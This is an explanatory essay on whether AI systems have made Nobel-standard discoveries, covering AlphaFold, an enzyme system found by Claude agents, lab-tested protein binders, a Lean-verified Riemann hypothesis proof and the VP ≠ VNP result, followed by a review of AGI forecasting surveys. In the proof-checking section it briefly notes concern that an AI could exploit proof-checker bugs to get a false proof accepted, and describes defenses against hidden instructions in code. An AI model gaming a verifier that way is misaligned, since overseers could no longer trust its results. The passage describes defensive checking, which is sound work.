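The first paper scored highest on originality, with 3 out of 4. This fits the view of Shalyt and colleagues that machines find judging ideas harder than coming up with them. But two projects are a small sample, and the agent had six days to answer questions on which the human authors had spent months. Giving a graduate student the same six days would show how much of the gap was due to the deadline.

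## Has an AI made a discovery of Nobel standard?

AI systems have contributed to work that won a Nobel Prize and, in November 2026, to a proof of the most famous open problem in mathematics. But whether an AI made either discovery depends on who chose the problem, who had the main idea, and how we know the result is right.

### What would count

The prize is a poor test. The science prizes go only to people, at most three at a time, and often decades after the discovery. Peter Higgs predicted a new particle in 1964 and shared the physics prize in 2013, the year after physicists detected it. Some great discoveries never win. Einstein received his prize for explaining the photoelectric effect, not for relativity, the discovery a machine would have to match to pass the Einstein test. There is also no Nobel Prize for mathematics, the field in which AI has achieved most.

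The Nobel Turing Challenge aims to build, by 2050, an AI that can make discoveries of Nobel quality largely by itself. It grew out of a 2020 workshop, and the Japanese systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano set it out in a paper the following year. Turing's name is there because the AI's science should be indistinguishable in quality from that of the best human scientists.

The challenge needs rules for deciding when somebody has met it. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, proposes these:

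- The discovery is new and important.
- The system contributed the decisive idea and didn't just retrieve it.
- The system worked with a high degree of autonomy, and records show this.
- The evidence is compelling, whether it comes from experiments or a formal proof.
- Other people have replicated or verified the result.
- The system communicated the result together with its limitations.
- The system can do the same for more than one problem.

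Ross King has a stake in the subject, having led the team that built Adam, a robot that formed and tested its own hypotheses about yeast genes in the 2000s. But he warns against declaring success after a single striking demonstration. Rediscovering something already known would not be enough either. The best evidence would be an AI solving an open problem, with the human contributions recorded before anyone knows the answer.

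King measures autonomy on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 1, a system performs one task that people have defined. At level 2, it links several tasks, but people step in repeatedly. At level 3, it runs the whole cycle of experiment and analysis on a question that people have set. At level 4, it forms its own smaller questions within a broad field, and at level 5 it finds important problems by itself. The type of human help matters as well as the amount, so replacing an empty bottle in the laboratory hardly counts compared with supplying the key insight.

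An AI can do research autonomously without making a major discovery. Adam chose its experiments, ran them with laboratory robots and revised its hypotheses based on the results, but its findings about yeast were never candidates for a Nobel Prize.

### AlphaFold and the 2024 prize

AlphaFold, by contrast, is very important but has little autonomy. Half of the 2024 chemistry prize went to Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper for AlphaFold 2, and the other half to the American biochemist David Baker for designing new proteins by computer.

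The evidence for AlphaFold's accuracy is very good. In a regular contest called CASP, teams predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answers. AlphaFold 2 won the 2020 contest by a wide margin, and its makers have since released predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins.

People did nearly everything that King's rules require the machine to do. Biologists had posed the problem decades earlier, and laboratories had measured the structures AlphaFold learned from. DeepMind's staff chose the problem, designed the network and decided what would count as success. King classes AlphaFold as a predictive tool, which puts it at about level 1.

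The prize was for the method, which people invented. It could be argued that the program deserves credit for discovery because it worked out 200 million structures that nobody had ever seen, but each prediction is more like a reading from a new instrument. Frits Zernike likewise won the 1953 physics prize for inventing an instrument, a microscope that made living cells easier to see.

### A new enzyme system with no known function

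On September 23, 2026, Anthropic made a much stronger claim about the machine's role. It reported in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its model had made a discovery in molecular biology "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The company had formed a biology research group that spring and built its own laboratory. In this group, Claude agents read papers and propose hypotheses, which human scientists test.

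The agents searched DNA data for systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They identified 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20 for further study, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026). MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) reports that 950 agents did the work in 21 hours. If every agent ran the whole time, they worked about 20,000 hours in total, or roughly ten years for one full-time researcher.

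The agents found a pattern of repeated DNA near a known enzyme. Anthropic says nobody had described this pattern before. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, reports that an agent spotted the repeats "by eye", which presumably means it noticed them while reading the sequence, without using a program designed to look for repeats.

Anthropic compared the pattern to CRISPR, the system of repeats and enzymes in bacteria that became the basis of modern gene editing. The comparison annoyed some biologists. One wrote in a widely shared post that finding a cluster of odd genes and repeats is often the easy part, and the head of the drug company Eli Lilly agreed. According to MIT Technology Review, critics also pointed to earlier research and accused Anthropic of exaggerating.

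The history of CRISPR supports the critics. Japanese researchers noticed the repeats in 1987 but didn't know what they did. Twenty years later, an experiment showed that the repeats help bacteria resist viruses, and five years after that, Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna turned the system into a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. They won the Nobel Prize in 2020 for the tool. Claude's discovery is at about the stage CRISPR had reached in 1987, and most odd patterns in DNA will never lead to anything comparable.

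Anthropic's announcement also mentions restriction enzymes, which cut DNA at specific short sequences, and Taq polymerase, which copies DNA at high temperatures. Werner Arber, Daniel Nathans and Hamilton Smith shared a Nobel Prize in 1978 for discovering restriction enzymes and applying them to genetics. Kary Mullis won one in 1993 for inventing PCR, the DNA-copying method that relies on Taq, but the people who first isolated Taq did not. Both prizes came after someone had shown what the enzyme did or how it could be used, which nobody has yet done for Claude's system.

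Some critics argue that no AI should be called a discoverer, because new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing stock of tools, and an AI is more like a microscope. That argument would also rule out human discoverers, who depend on colleagues and instruments but still get credit for their own part. If Anthropic's description is accurate, the agents chose which 20 of 3,500 things to look at, which a microscope doesn't do, and the finding's main weakness is that its importance is unknown.

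### Protein designs that worked in the laboratory

Another of Anthropic's 2026 projects produced much clearer laboratory results. In August, the company had two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, design small proteins, called binders, to stick to particular targets. Binders can be a first step towards a drug that blocks something harmful. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) reports that the models succeeded for 14 of 15 targets.

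The training company Enterprise DNA (2026) reports that laboratory tests confirmed 354 binders among 1,320 designs, or about 27%. It puts the range at 22% to 35%, depending on the setup, and the usual rate in current work at 10–15%. Some targets are much easier than others, so comparing these rates is only a rough guide unless they come from the same targets.

Getting a design to work in a test tube is an achievement for a model trained mainly on text. But Claude was running existing protein-design programs, much as a skilled technician would, and Baker had already won his half of the 2024 prize for computational protein design. The binders were new molecules, but the idea behind them wasn't new, so they wouldn't have been a Nobel-level discovery even if all 1,320 designs had worked.

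### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about how the prime numbers are spread out. A prime, such as 7 or 13, can be divided evenly only by itself and one. There are 455,052,511 primes below ten billion, and a formula used since the nineteenth century overestimates this count by only about 3,100. The hypothesis implies that, as the primes are counted up to higher limits, the error can't grow much faster than the square root of the limit. For ten billion, that square root is 100,000.

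Bernhard Riemann linked the primes to what mathematicians now call the zeta function. For large enough values of *s*, it is the sum

1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and mathematicians have a way to extend it to other values, including complex numbers. At some of these values the function equals zero. Each of these zeros adds a kind of wave to the count of primes, and the zero's position determines how quickly the wave grows. Riemann proposed that all the zeros, apart from one well-understood set, lie on a single straight line. If one of them lay off the line, the primes would bunch together more than they do in an orderly pattern.

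Nobody had to find this problem, because Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof, as Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. It is harder to say who had the idea for the proof. The main evidence is a statement by Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who announced the proof. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes it at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

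Alpöge started from a method that the Soviet mathematician Sergei Stepanov devised in the 1960s for a simpler version of the hypothesis, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. There, the task comes down to showing that a curve can't have too many points of a certain kind. Stepanov built a polynomial that equals zero at every such point, and does so several times over, as (*x* − 3)² does at 3. A polynomial of degree *D* can have at most *D* zeros when repeated ones count separately. If it has *N* points with *m* zeros at each, then

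*N* × *m* ≤ *D*, so *N* ≤ *D*/*m*

With a degree of 100 and ten zeros at each point, for example, there can be at most ten points.

Mathematicians show that a polynomial's zero is repeated by differentiating the polynomial, but a whole number such as 5 can't be differentiated in the same way. This had kept Stepanov's method from working for ordinary primes. Alpöge says he saw how to combine two ideas in a simplified setting and guided the work to the right full-scale version. Claude then suggested a way to imitate repeated zeros with a long chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one kind of highly symmetrical function into another. For a weighted count of the primes up to *X*, the chain would have √*X* steps. Alpöge expected this suggestion to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and says there were tens like it.

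He also wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline runs from October 6, when OpenAI announced a result about Stepanov's method, to November 16. The proof therefore drew on work by at least one other AI, as well as Alpöge's guidance and 160 years of human mathematics. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

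Alpöge works for Anthropic, which makes Claude, so he has an interest in giving the model credit. But he is also giving up credit for a famous proof, which few mathematicians would do lightly. Still, only he and his colleagues saw how the work went, and he may sincerely misjudge how much his own remarks helped. Anthropic could test this by giving the same model the problem again from the beginning, without his guidance. The model couldn't have memorised the answer, because its training ended before the proof existed. If it found a proof by itself, the case for calling the discovery Claude's would be far stronger.

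### How mathematicians checked it

Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. No human could read it in a reasonable time, but dozens of volunteers ran it on their own machines within a day.

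The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks. Volunteers confirmed that the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, matches what Riemann meant, and that the code runs without errors. Two separate tools showed that Alpöge's final theorem is exactly the one in the library, which rules out a proof of some easier statement with a similar name. Several independent programs checked the logic, working from a plain copy of the proof so that no hidden instructions in the code could interfere.

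The last check mattered more than it would have a year earlier because, as Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche*, AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers. Some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug to get a false proof accepted, although Breitner has not seen a model try this unless asked to. The volunteers used a checker that Breitner had just written, which comes with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false result.

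A human proof has not fared as well. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours. Masullo says the draft is far from ready.

The checks show that the Riemann hypothesis is true but don't explain why. Written versions of Alpöge's proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, and Alpöge has not published them. The mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that people prize the problem partly because a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new link between distant areas. If that new mathematics is in the code, other people still have to extract it, and they have started. On December 1, hundreds of mathematicians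 crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

### A result from theoretical computer science

Three days after Alpöge's announcement, AI proved a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had made in 1979. It is about square tables of numbers and two ways of combining their entries. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, these are:

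determinant = *ad* − *bc*

permanent = *ad* + *bc*

The permanent looks simpler than the determinant because it has no minus signs. For a table with 20 rows and 20 columns, both formulas have about 2.4 billion billion terms. The determinant's minus signs allow much cancellation, so a computer can use a shortcut that takes only a few thousand steps. Nobody had found a comparable shortcut for the permanent. Valiant conjectured that none exists, meaning no method built from addition and multiplication can keep the number of steps below some fixed power of the table's size.

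Mathematicians call this conjecture VP ≠ VNP. It is related to P versus NP, the still-open question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) reports that Anthropic released a proof first, that OpenAI followed within hours, and that both proofs had versions checked in Lean. Lance Fortnow, who wrote a book about P versus NP, called the result "the most important computational complexity result of the year".

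Two companies reached the same result almost simultaneously, which is good evidence that the ability isn't confined to one system or one gifted user. It is weaker evidence of autonomy, because both companies knew exactly which problem to attack and it is unclear how much their staff helped. OpenAI's large release in October is better evidence of autonomy. Torres cites a report that most of its results came from a single prompt, whereas Alpöge worked with Claude for months. Torres gives the number of results as 377 and Williams gives it as 706, presumably because people counted different things, but even the lower figure easily meets King's demand for success on more than one problem.

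A computer can't check whether a result is important. Over the Thanksgiving weekend, rumours spread that Anthropic had found a fast way to factor large numbers, which would have broken much of the encryption on the internet. The company then announced that it had found an attack on a little-used encryption system. The attack would need a quantum computer with more quantum bits than there are atoms in the known universe. Such a result may be correct and new, but it is far below Nobel standard.

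### Solving a problem and finding one

Riemann and Valiant posed these problems long before anyone built a language model, so the proofs don't meet Hassabis's demand for a machine that asks such questions itself. But AI systems have begun to help choose what to study.

The simplest way to choose a problem is to pick one that people have already posed. *How I Vibed a Proof of Conway's Conjecture* (Abramov, 2026) describes how a programmer with little mathematical training asked Claude to choose an open problem about surreal numbers, a number system that includes infinitely large and infinitely small quantities. They settled on a 50-year-old problem from the British mathematician John Conway. Conway conjectured that if two products of surreal numbers are equal, their factors can be split into smaller pieces that explain why.

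Ordinary whole numbers have this property. For example, 6 × 10 equals 4 × 15, where 6 = 2 × 3, 10 = 2 × 5, 4 = 2 × 2 and 15 = 3 × 5, so the same four numbers (2, 3, 2 and 5) make up both products. After a month of Abramov's spare time and a lot of computing, Claude proved that the conjecture holds for Conway's infinite whole numbers too. Claude's choice of problem was useful, but Conway had already judged the question worth asking.

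A result from August comes closer to what Hassabis wants. Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The model failed, but it proved something else about the primes. It was sceptical of its result at first, then offered to write a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check the proof, which Alpöge and a colleague did. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged the hypothesis no closer to a proof, but called the result AI's first major advance on the distribution of primes. Nobody had asked for this theorem, so the model must have recognised that it was worth keeping. That is part of the judgement that Shalyt and colleagues thought AI lacked, although the result built on mathematicians' earlier work on related questions.

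The enzyme system may be the best example of a machine finding a new question. Claude's agents found a pattern that biologists hadn't been asking about, and nobody yet knows what it does. If the answer turns out to be important, the agents will have posed a good question, as the researchers who noticed the CRISPR repeats did in 1987. On this reading, the enzyme system, the most modest of the autumn's announcements, is closer to what Hassabis asks for than the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is.

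### Why experiments slow everything down

Verifying the proof of the Riemann hypothesis took one day, while checking what an enzyme does can take years. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, argues that this difference explains much of AI's success in mathematics. When checking takes almost no time or money, a system can generate huge numbers of candidates, discard the failures and learn from the results. In biology and medicine, each test is slow and expensive, and often settles only part of the question.

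Suppose one idea in a thousand is good. A mathematical system that checks a thousand ideas an hour will find a good one about every hour, while a laboratory that tests one idea a week would need about 19 years to find one. The laboratory needs to start with far better ideas, which is why Hassabis and others emphasise judgement so much.

A successful experiment in a single laboratory, whether a person or a machine designed it, is also weaker evidence than a proof that has passed several independent checkers, because the result may not hold under other conditions. King describes a study in which Eve, Adam's successor, tested claims from published cancer research with two teams of people and different cell lines. The tests gave significant evidence that 43 of the claims were repeatable under similar conditions, but gave evidence for only 22 that they held when the conditions changed.

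Theories in fundamental physics can be even harder to test. A theory of quantum gravity would have to combine general relativity with quantum mechanics, and physicists have proposed several candidates, including string theory. The effects that would distinguish these theories become strong only at energies about a million billion times higher than those of the largest particle collider. A language model can write a new framework of this kind in an afternoon. Physicists could check whether its equations are consistent and reproduce Newton's and Einstein's results where those are known to work. Passing those checks would make the framework worth reading, but string theory has met that standard for decades and has not won a Nobel Prize.

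An AI's theory would need to make a testable prediction that other theories don't. For example, Einstein used general relativity to predict that the Sun bends starlight by 1.7 arcseconds, and astronomers confirmed this four years after he completed the theory. Without a prediction like this, an AI's proposal for quantum gravity should count as a hypothesis, however elegant.

### The cases judged by King's rules

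The table applies King's rules to the main cases. The autonomy levels are rough estimates from what the companies have disclosed.

| Case | Who chose the problem | Source of the main idea | How people checked it | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | People | People | Contest with unreleased answers | 1 |
| Enzyme system | People chose the field, agents the target | Agents | Function still unknown | 3–4, except for laboratory work |
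| Protein binders | People | Existing design methods | Laboratory binding tests | 2–3 |
| Riemann hypothesis | Riemann, 1859 | Alpöge and Claude | Several proof checkers | 2–3 |
| VP ≠ VNP | Valiant, 1979 | AI models, with an unclear amount of human help | Lean | Unclear |

AlphaFold is a discovery of Nobel standard that people made with AI. The binders fall short because the idea behind them is not novel enough, and better laboratory results would not change that. The enzyme system does not yet meet the standard for importance, but it could if somebody finds out what it does.

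The VP ≠ VNP result meets the criteria of novelty and verification. It is a major result in its field, but so far it matters mostly to complexity theorists. No one can judge how much of the work the AI systems did until the companies publish a record of what their staff did.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the strongest case. No one seriously disputes its importance, it is better verified than almost any human proof of comparable length, and AI has solved enough other problems to show that it was not a fluke. Alpöge says Claude also supplied many of the decisive ideas. The proof qualifies if Nobel-level discovery means a finding of that importance to which an AI made an essential creative contribution.

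It doesn't yet meet King's stricter standard. An expert chose the approach and steered the work, the only account of who did what comes from a participant, and nobody has published an explanation that mathematicians can follow. A readable paper would fix the last problem, and a second run without Alpöge could settle the other two.

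## When did forecasters expect these milestones, and how have they fared?

Since the early 1970s, pollsters have usually asked AI researchers for a single date when machines would match people. A small 2009 survey is more useful for judging individual markers because it covered conversation, schoolwork and Nobel-quality science separately. Machines have since achieved some version of each.

### Twenty-one specialists in 2009

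For *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference in Washington, DC, for researchers who hoped to build general intelligence. Eleven were at universities, including six PhD students. Eight did research at companies and independent organisations, one was an administrator at a non-profit, and one was a patent attorney.

The respondents estimated when AI would reach four milestones: passing the Turing test, solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil (aged about nine), doing Nobel-quality science, and surpassing people altogether. For each milestone, they gave a best guess and the years by which they thought the chance of reaching it would be, for example, 10% and 90%.

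AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014) gives median dates for the Turing test of 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%, treating best guesses as 50% dates. For two of the other milestones, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives 50% dates of 2030 for third-grade work and 2045 for Nobel-quality science.

Individual forecasts varied widely around these medians. According to destinyland's summary in *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*, seven people expected Nobel-quality work within 20 years, and five expected superhuman intelligence to arrive with it. But *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), a blog post named after the survey article, notes that a significant share answered "never", particularly for superhuman intelligence.

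GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute Turing test in 2025, fifteen years before the median date of 2040. That doesn't make the forecast a bad one, because the typical respondent gave a pass by 2025 about a 20% chance, assuming the chance rose steadily from 10% in 2020 to 50% in 2040.

The milestone may not have been reached yet. When some respondents asked which Turing test the surveyors meant, the surveyors encouraged them to think of a one-hour version, because chatbots might pass a five-minute test by cheating. The longest controlled test of current models lasted 15 minutes, so the 2040 forecast is still open if the test must last an hour.

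The respondents look more clearly wrong about money. The surveyors asked how the dates would change if AGI research received $100 billion a year (a typing error made this $1 billion on some forms). The respondents moved their dates by only a few years, and several thought so much money would slow the field by attracting administrators and opportunists. Many believed progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable researchers. They were partly right, since a small team at Google invented the transformer, but turning that idea into today's models took enormous amounts of expensive computing.

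### Which milestone would come first?

Nearly all respondents thought superhuman intelligence would come last or at the same time as the other three milestones, which is close to true by definition. They did not agree on the order of the other three, which surprised the surveyors.

One respondent argued that Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine in Turing's game must "skillfully hide such mental superiorities". Another thought that both would require the same kinds of intelligence, but that a machine taking the Turing test would also have to fake human irrationality, imperfection and emotion. A respondent also pointed out that human minds get bored, wander off and think about sex, and that a developer would have little reason to copy these traits because they don't help with science.

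The respondents were right that the Turing test rewards faking weakness. *How to test for artificial general intelligence* notes that programs in the Loebner Prize contests needed to imitate human typing errors to fool the judges. GPT-4.5 won about twice as often with a persona as without one. But the respondents overestimated how hard the faking would be. They expected a brilliant machine that would have to learn, at great expense, to act ordinary. GPT-4.5 needed only a written prompt, and it was nowhere near Nobel standard.

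Another respondent thought that better language software might pass a third-grade exam without matching the intelligence of a child that age. This prediction has held up very well. Language models could do most written schoolwork at that level by about 2023, but in late 2026 robots running on much stronger models still struggled to handle cooking pots.

The order in which the milestones arrived depends on how strictly one reads them:

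| Milestone | 50% date in the 2009 survey | Easier reading | Stricter reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-grade level | 2030 | Written schoolwork: about 2023 | Everything a nine-year-old can do: not yet |
| Turing test | 2040 | Five minutes: 2025 | One hour: apparently untested |
| Nobel-quality science | 2045 | Essential AI contribution to a discovery of that importance: November 2026 | AI working largely alone: not yet shown |

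On the easier readings of the milestones, the median forecasts had the order right. Someone who requires an hour-long Turing test but accepts the proof of the Riemann hypothesis can say that Nobel-level work came first, as the dissenters expected. Someone who also requires a machine with all the abilities of a nine-year-old can add, as Minsky might have, that this milestone will come after Nobel-level work.

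The forecasts placed the milestones too far apart on any of these readings. The medians spread the three over 15 years, but the easier versions all arrived within about four years. Most respondents expected human-level AI to come from combining many techniques, so each milestone might have needed its own advances. Instead, developers reached all three by training larger language models and then training them to reason. When milestones share a cause, reaching one is evidence that the others may be close.

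### Who answers, and what the question says

AI Impacts suspects that people who attend a conference on building AGI are unusually optimistic about it. An earlier poll supports this. At a 2006 meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 41% of respondents thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. But that poll's question was also more demanding, so the audience explains only part of the difference in results.

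Müller and Bostrom offer a fairer comparison, because in 2012 and 2013 they asked four groups the same question about human-level AI. People from two AGI conferences gave a median of 2040 for a 50% chance, and the most-cited authors in AI gave 2050. That ten-year gap is noticeable but much smaller than either group's uncertainty, since each group's dates for a 10% and a 90% chance were more than 40 years apart.

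The response rate was 65% among AGI conference-goers, 29% among the most-cited authors and about 10% among members of a Greek professional association. People who think the question is silly are probably less likely to answer it, so the real gap between the groups may be larger.

The wording of a question can matter much more. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers about human-level AI in two ways. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* reports median dates of 2056 or later when the researchers were asked directly, and 2106 or later when they were asked by way of specific occupations. The answers differed by about 50 years, even though a machine that can do every task should also be able to do every job.

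*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 follow-up survey of 296 researchers, some of whom had also answered in 2016. The returning researchers moved the year by which they saw a 50% chance of human-level AI from 2062 to 2076. Yet the 2019 group as a whole expected many individual milestones sooner than the 2016 group had, including a machine that could compose a Top-40 hit and one that could assemble any LEGO set. The two results are compatible if people come to see a task as less significant once it looks achievable. The move to a later date now looks badly timed, because language models began improving rapidly around 2019.

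### Betting on the Millennium Prize problems

The recent forecasts best suited to scoring are about mathematics. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel, LEAP, how likely AI was to solve one or "substantially assist" in solving one. For this question, the panel included 277 experts and 58 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests.

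In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the experts' median forecasts were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the general public gave similar forecasts. The experts disagreed widely. For 2030, the most confident quarter gave at least 50% and the least confident quarter gave 10% or less.

Quanta Magazine reported that in September 2026 a model solved the Navier–Stokes problem with a proof verified in Lean. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Under the official rules the event hasn't happened yet, though an ordinary reader would conclude that it happened about a year after the survey.

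The question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute does, as Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Rules* require that at least two years pass after a solution appears in a qualifying outlet and that mathematicians generally accept it. Five specialists must also agree that the AI's part was original, important and probably impossible without AI. A proof from September 2026 can't meet these conditions before late 2028. Mayland noticed the two-year rule and put the chance at 2% for 2027 and 40% for 2030.

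Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score:

score = (forecast − outcome)²

Each score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the question for 2027 resolves as "no", the experts' 10% will score 0.01 and Mayland's 2% will score 0.0004. If a computer-checked proof had been enough for a "yes", their scores would have been 0.81 and 0.96, close to the worst possible score of 1. Mayland's 2% was based on a correct reading of the rules, so his forecast for 2030 is a better guide to how hard he thought the mathematics was. If the Clay Institute recognises one of the proofs by then, he will score 0.36, against 0.64 for the typical expert.

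Panel members' written reasons are more informative than their scores. Confident forecasters pointed out that computers can check mathematics, and expected language models to succeed with tools such as Lean. Doubtful forecasters thought the problems needed deep new concepts that current types of model couldn't produce, and noted that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. The confident group's reasoning fits what happened in 2026 quite well.

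Many of the confident forecasters also relied on Hassabis, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians might solve one of the problems within a year and a half. Some other forecasters dismissed this as corporate talk. A rival company was the first to solve one, about two months later than he had suggested.

*When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), an open question on the forecasting site Metaculus, requires the AI to be "operating independently" and the solution to be published in a peer-reviewed journal. In January 2025 the median forecast was December 2033. By June 2026, three months before the Navier–Stokes proof, the median had moved later, to December 2035, and the estimated chance of a solution before 2030 had fallen from 39% to 27%. Only 17 people had made forecasts, so a few newcomers could have caused the change. The question's terms may also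 keep it open for some time, since somebody must decide how independently a model worked and journals will need to review the proof.

No comparable public question seems to cover an AI discovery of Nobel standard in physics, chemistry or medicine. The bet between Marcus and Brundage comes closest, but it requires discoveries made with little or no human help. This condition would probably exclude the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because Alpöge guided the work for weeks.

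### Too early, then too late

Forecasts from the field's first decades, such as Turing's and Minsky's, tended to put milestones too early, while recent misses have put them too late. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

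If a forecaster's percentages are reliable, events given a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 tries. The tournament had 172 questions, so one surprise of this size means little. The misses on AI are more worrying because they are consistently in the same direction. In April and May 2026, LEAP's experts forecast the longest software task that an AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours, and a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

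There is reason to be careful with this pattern, because a list of recent misses will contain a larger share of overly cautious forecasts than a complete record would. In 2026, a forecast of 2040 can be shown wrong only if the event has already happened. If the forecast was too optimistic, that won't be clear until 2040.

The same panel gave much later dates for AGI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' figures together imply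 roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

This date is ten years later than the one Müller and Bostrom found in 2013, despite the progress in AI since then. Their definition required only typical human performance in most professions, so the standard has risen as AI has improved. They also remarked that AI predictions tend to cluster around 25 years away, regardless of when they are made. Their median was 27 years away, and the panel's was 24. The similarity suggests that people are partly converting a feeling that AGI is far off but within reach into a year. The panel also answered before that autumn's mathematical results, which may have changed some minds.

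### Anthropic's staff and the American public

In August 2026, Anthropic asked its own staff and a sample of American adults what AI could already do and what it would be able to do later. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

This was the hardest of eight tasks, which started with writing everyday emails. According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), people judged only whether AI would be technically able to do each task, regardless of whether anyone would use it that way. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed about how fast it would improve, so showing the public another list of current achievements might not do much to close the gap.

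The researchers think the groups differ because they have had different experiences of AI. Among adults who used it at work, 26% said that it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. People who have seen AI speed up their own work that much will probably find it easier to imagine the same happening in a laboratory. But staff also chose to work at an AI company, have an interest in its success, and may see models before the public does. The survey can't separate these explanations. Comparing new employees' answers from their first week with their answers a year later would help, because it would hold their choice of employer constant.

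The samples have some weaknesses. The 10,980 adults came from an opt-in online panel, which excludes people who don't use the internet. Only half of them answered about 2030, and the rest about 2027. They could also choose "don't know", which 12–21% did depending on the question, and the researchers left those answers out. The 1,334 employees could skip a question but couldn't choose "don't know". If uncertain adults tend to doubt that AI will make great discoveries, 39% is too high. These weaknesses couldn't plausibly explain a gap of 52 percentage points.

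The pollsters repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in late September. The share expecting a Nobel-level discovery rose five points to 44%, the largest change on any question and more than chance would normally produce with samples of this size. The Navier–Stokes proof had appeared that month, although the survey doesn't show whether people had heard of it.

Whether the two groups' forecasts prove right will depend on what counts as a Nobel-level discovery. If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts, the 39% were right, and AI reached the milestone three months after they answered. If the discovery has to be in a field with a Nobel Prize, one candidate is Claude's unexplained enzyme system, but biologists may need most of the time until 2030 to find out what it does.

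## Do these milestones measure progress towards general intelligence?

In November 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired. Transpolitica's *Measuring AGI* calls the timescale ridiculous in hindsight. The chess prediction came true thirty years late with Deep Blue's win, which turned out to be a poor sign of general intelligence. People who now watch for proofs, inventions and discoveries need a reason to think these are better signs.

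### What makes a good marker

A good marker meets four conditions. Systems without general ability should hardly ever reach it, but those with it usually should, because otherwise people can't learn much from a system's failure to reach the marker. It should come early enough for people to act on it. People should also agree on how to judge it before anyone tries.

Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* gives an example of a loosely defined milestone. In 1984 a publisher released *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a book by a simple program called Racter. The book attracted interest only because a computer had written it. Anyone who had chosen "the first published book by a machine" as a marker would have had to count it, even though Racter had none of the abilities that writers need. A better milestone would exclude work that people value only because a machine wrote it.

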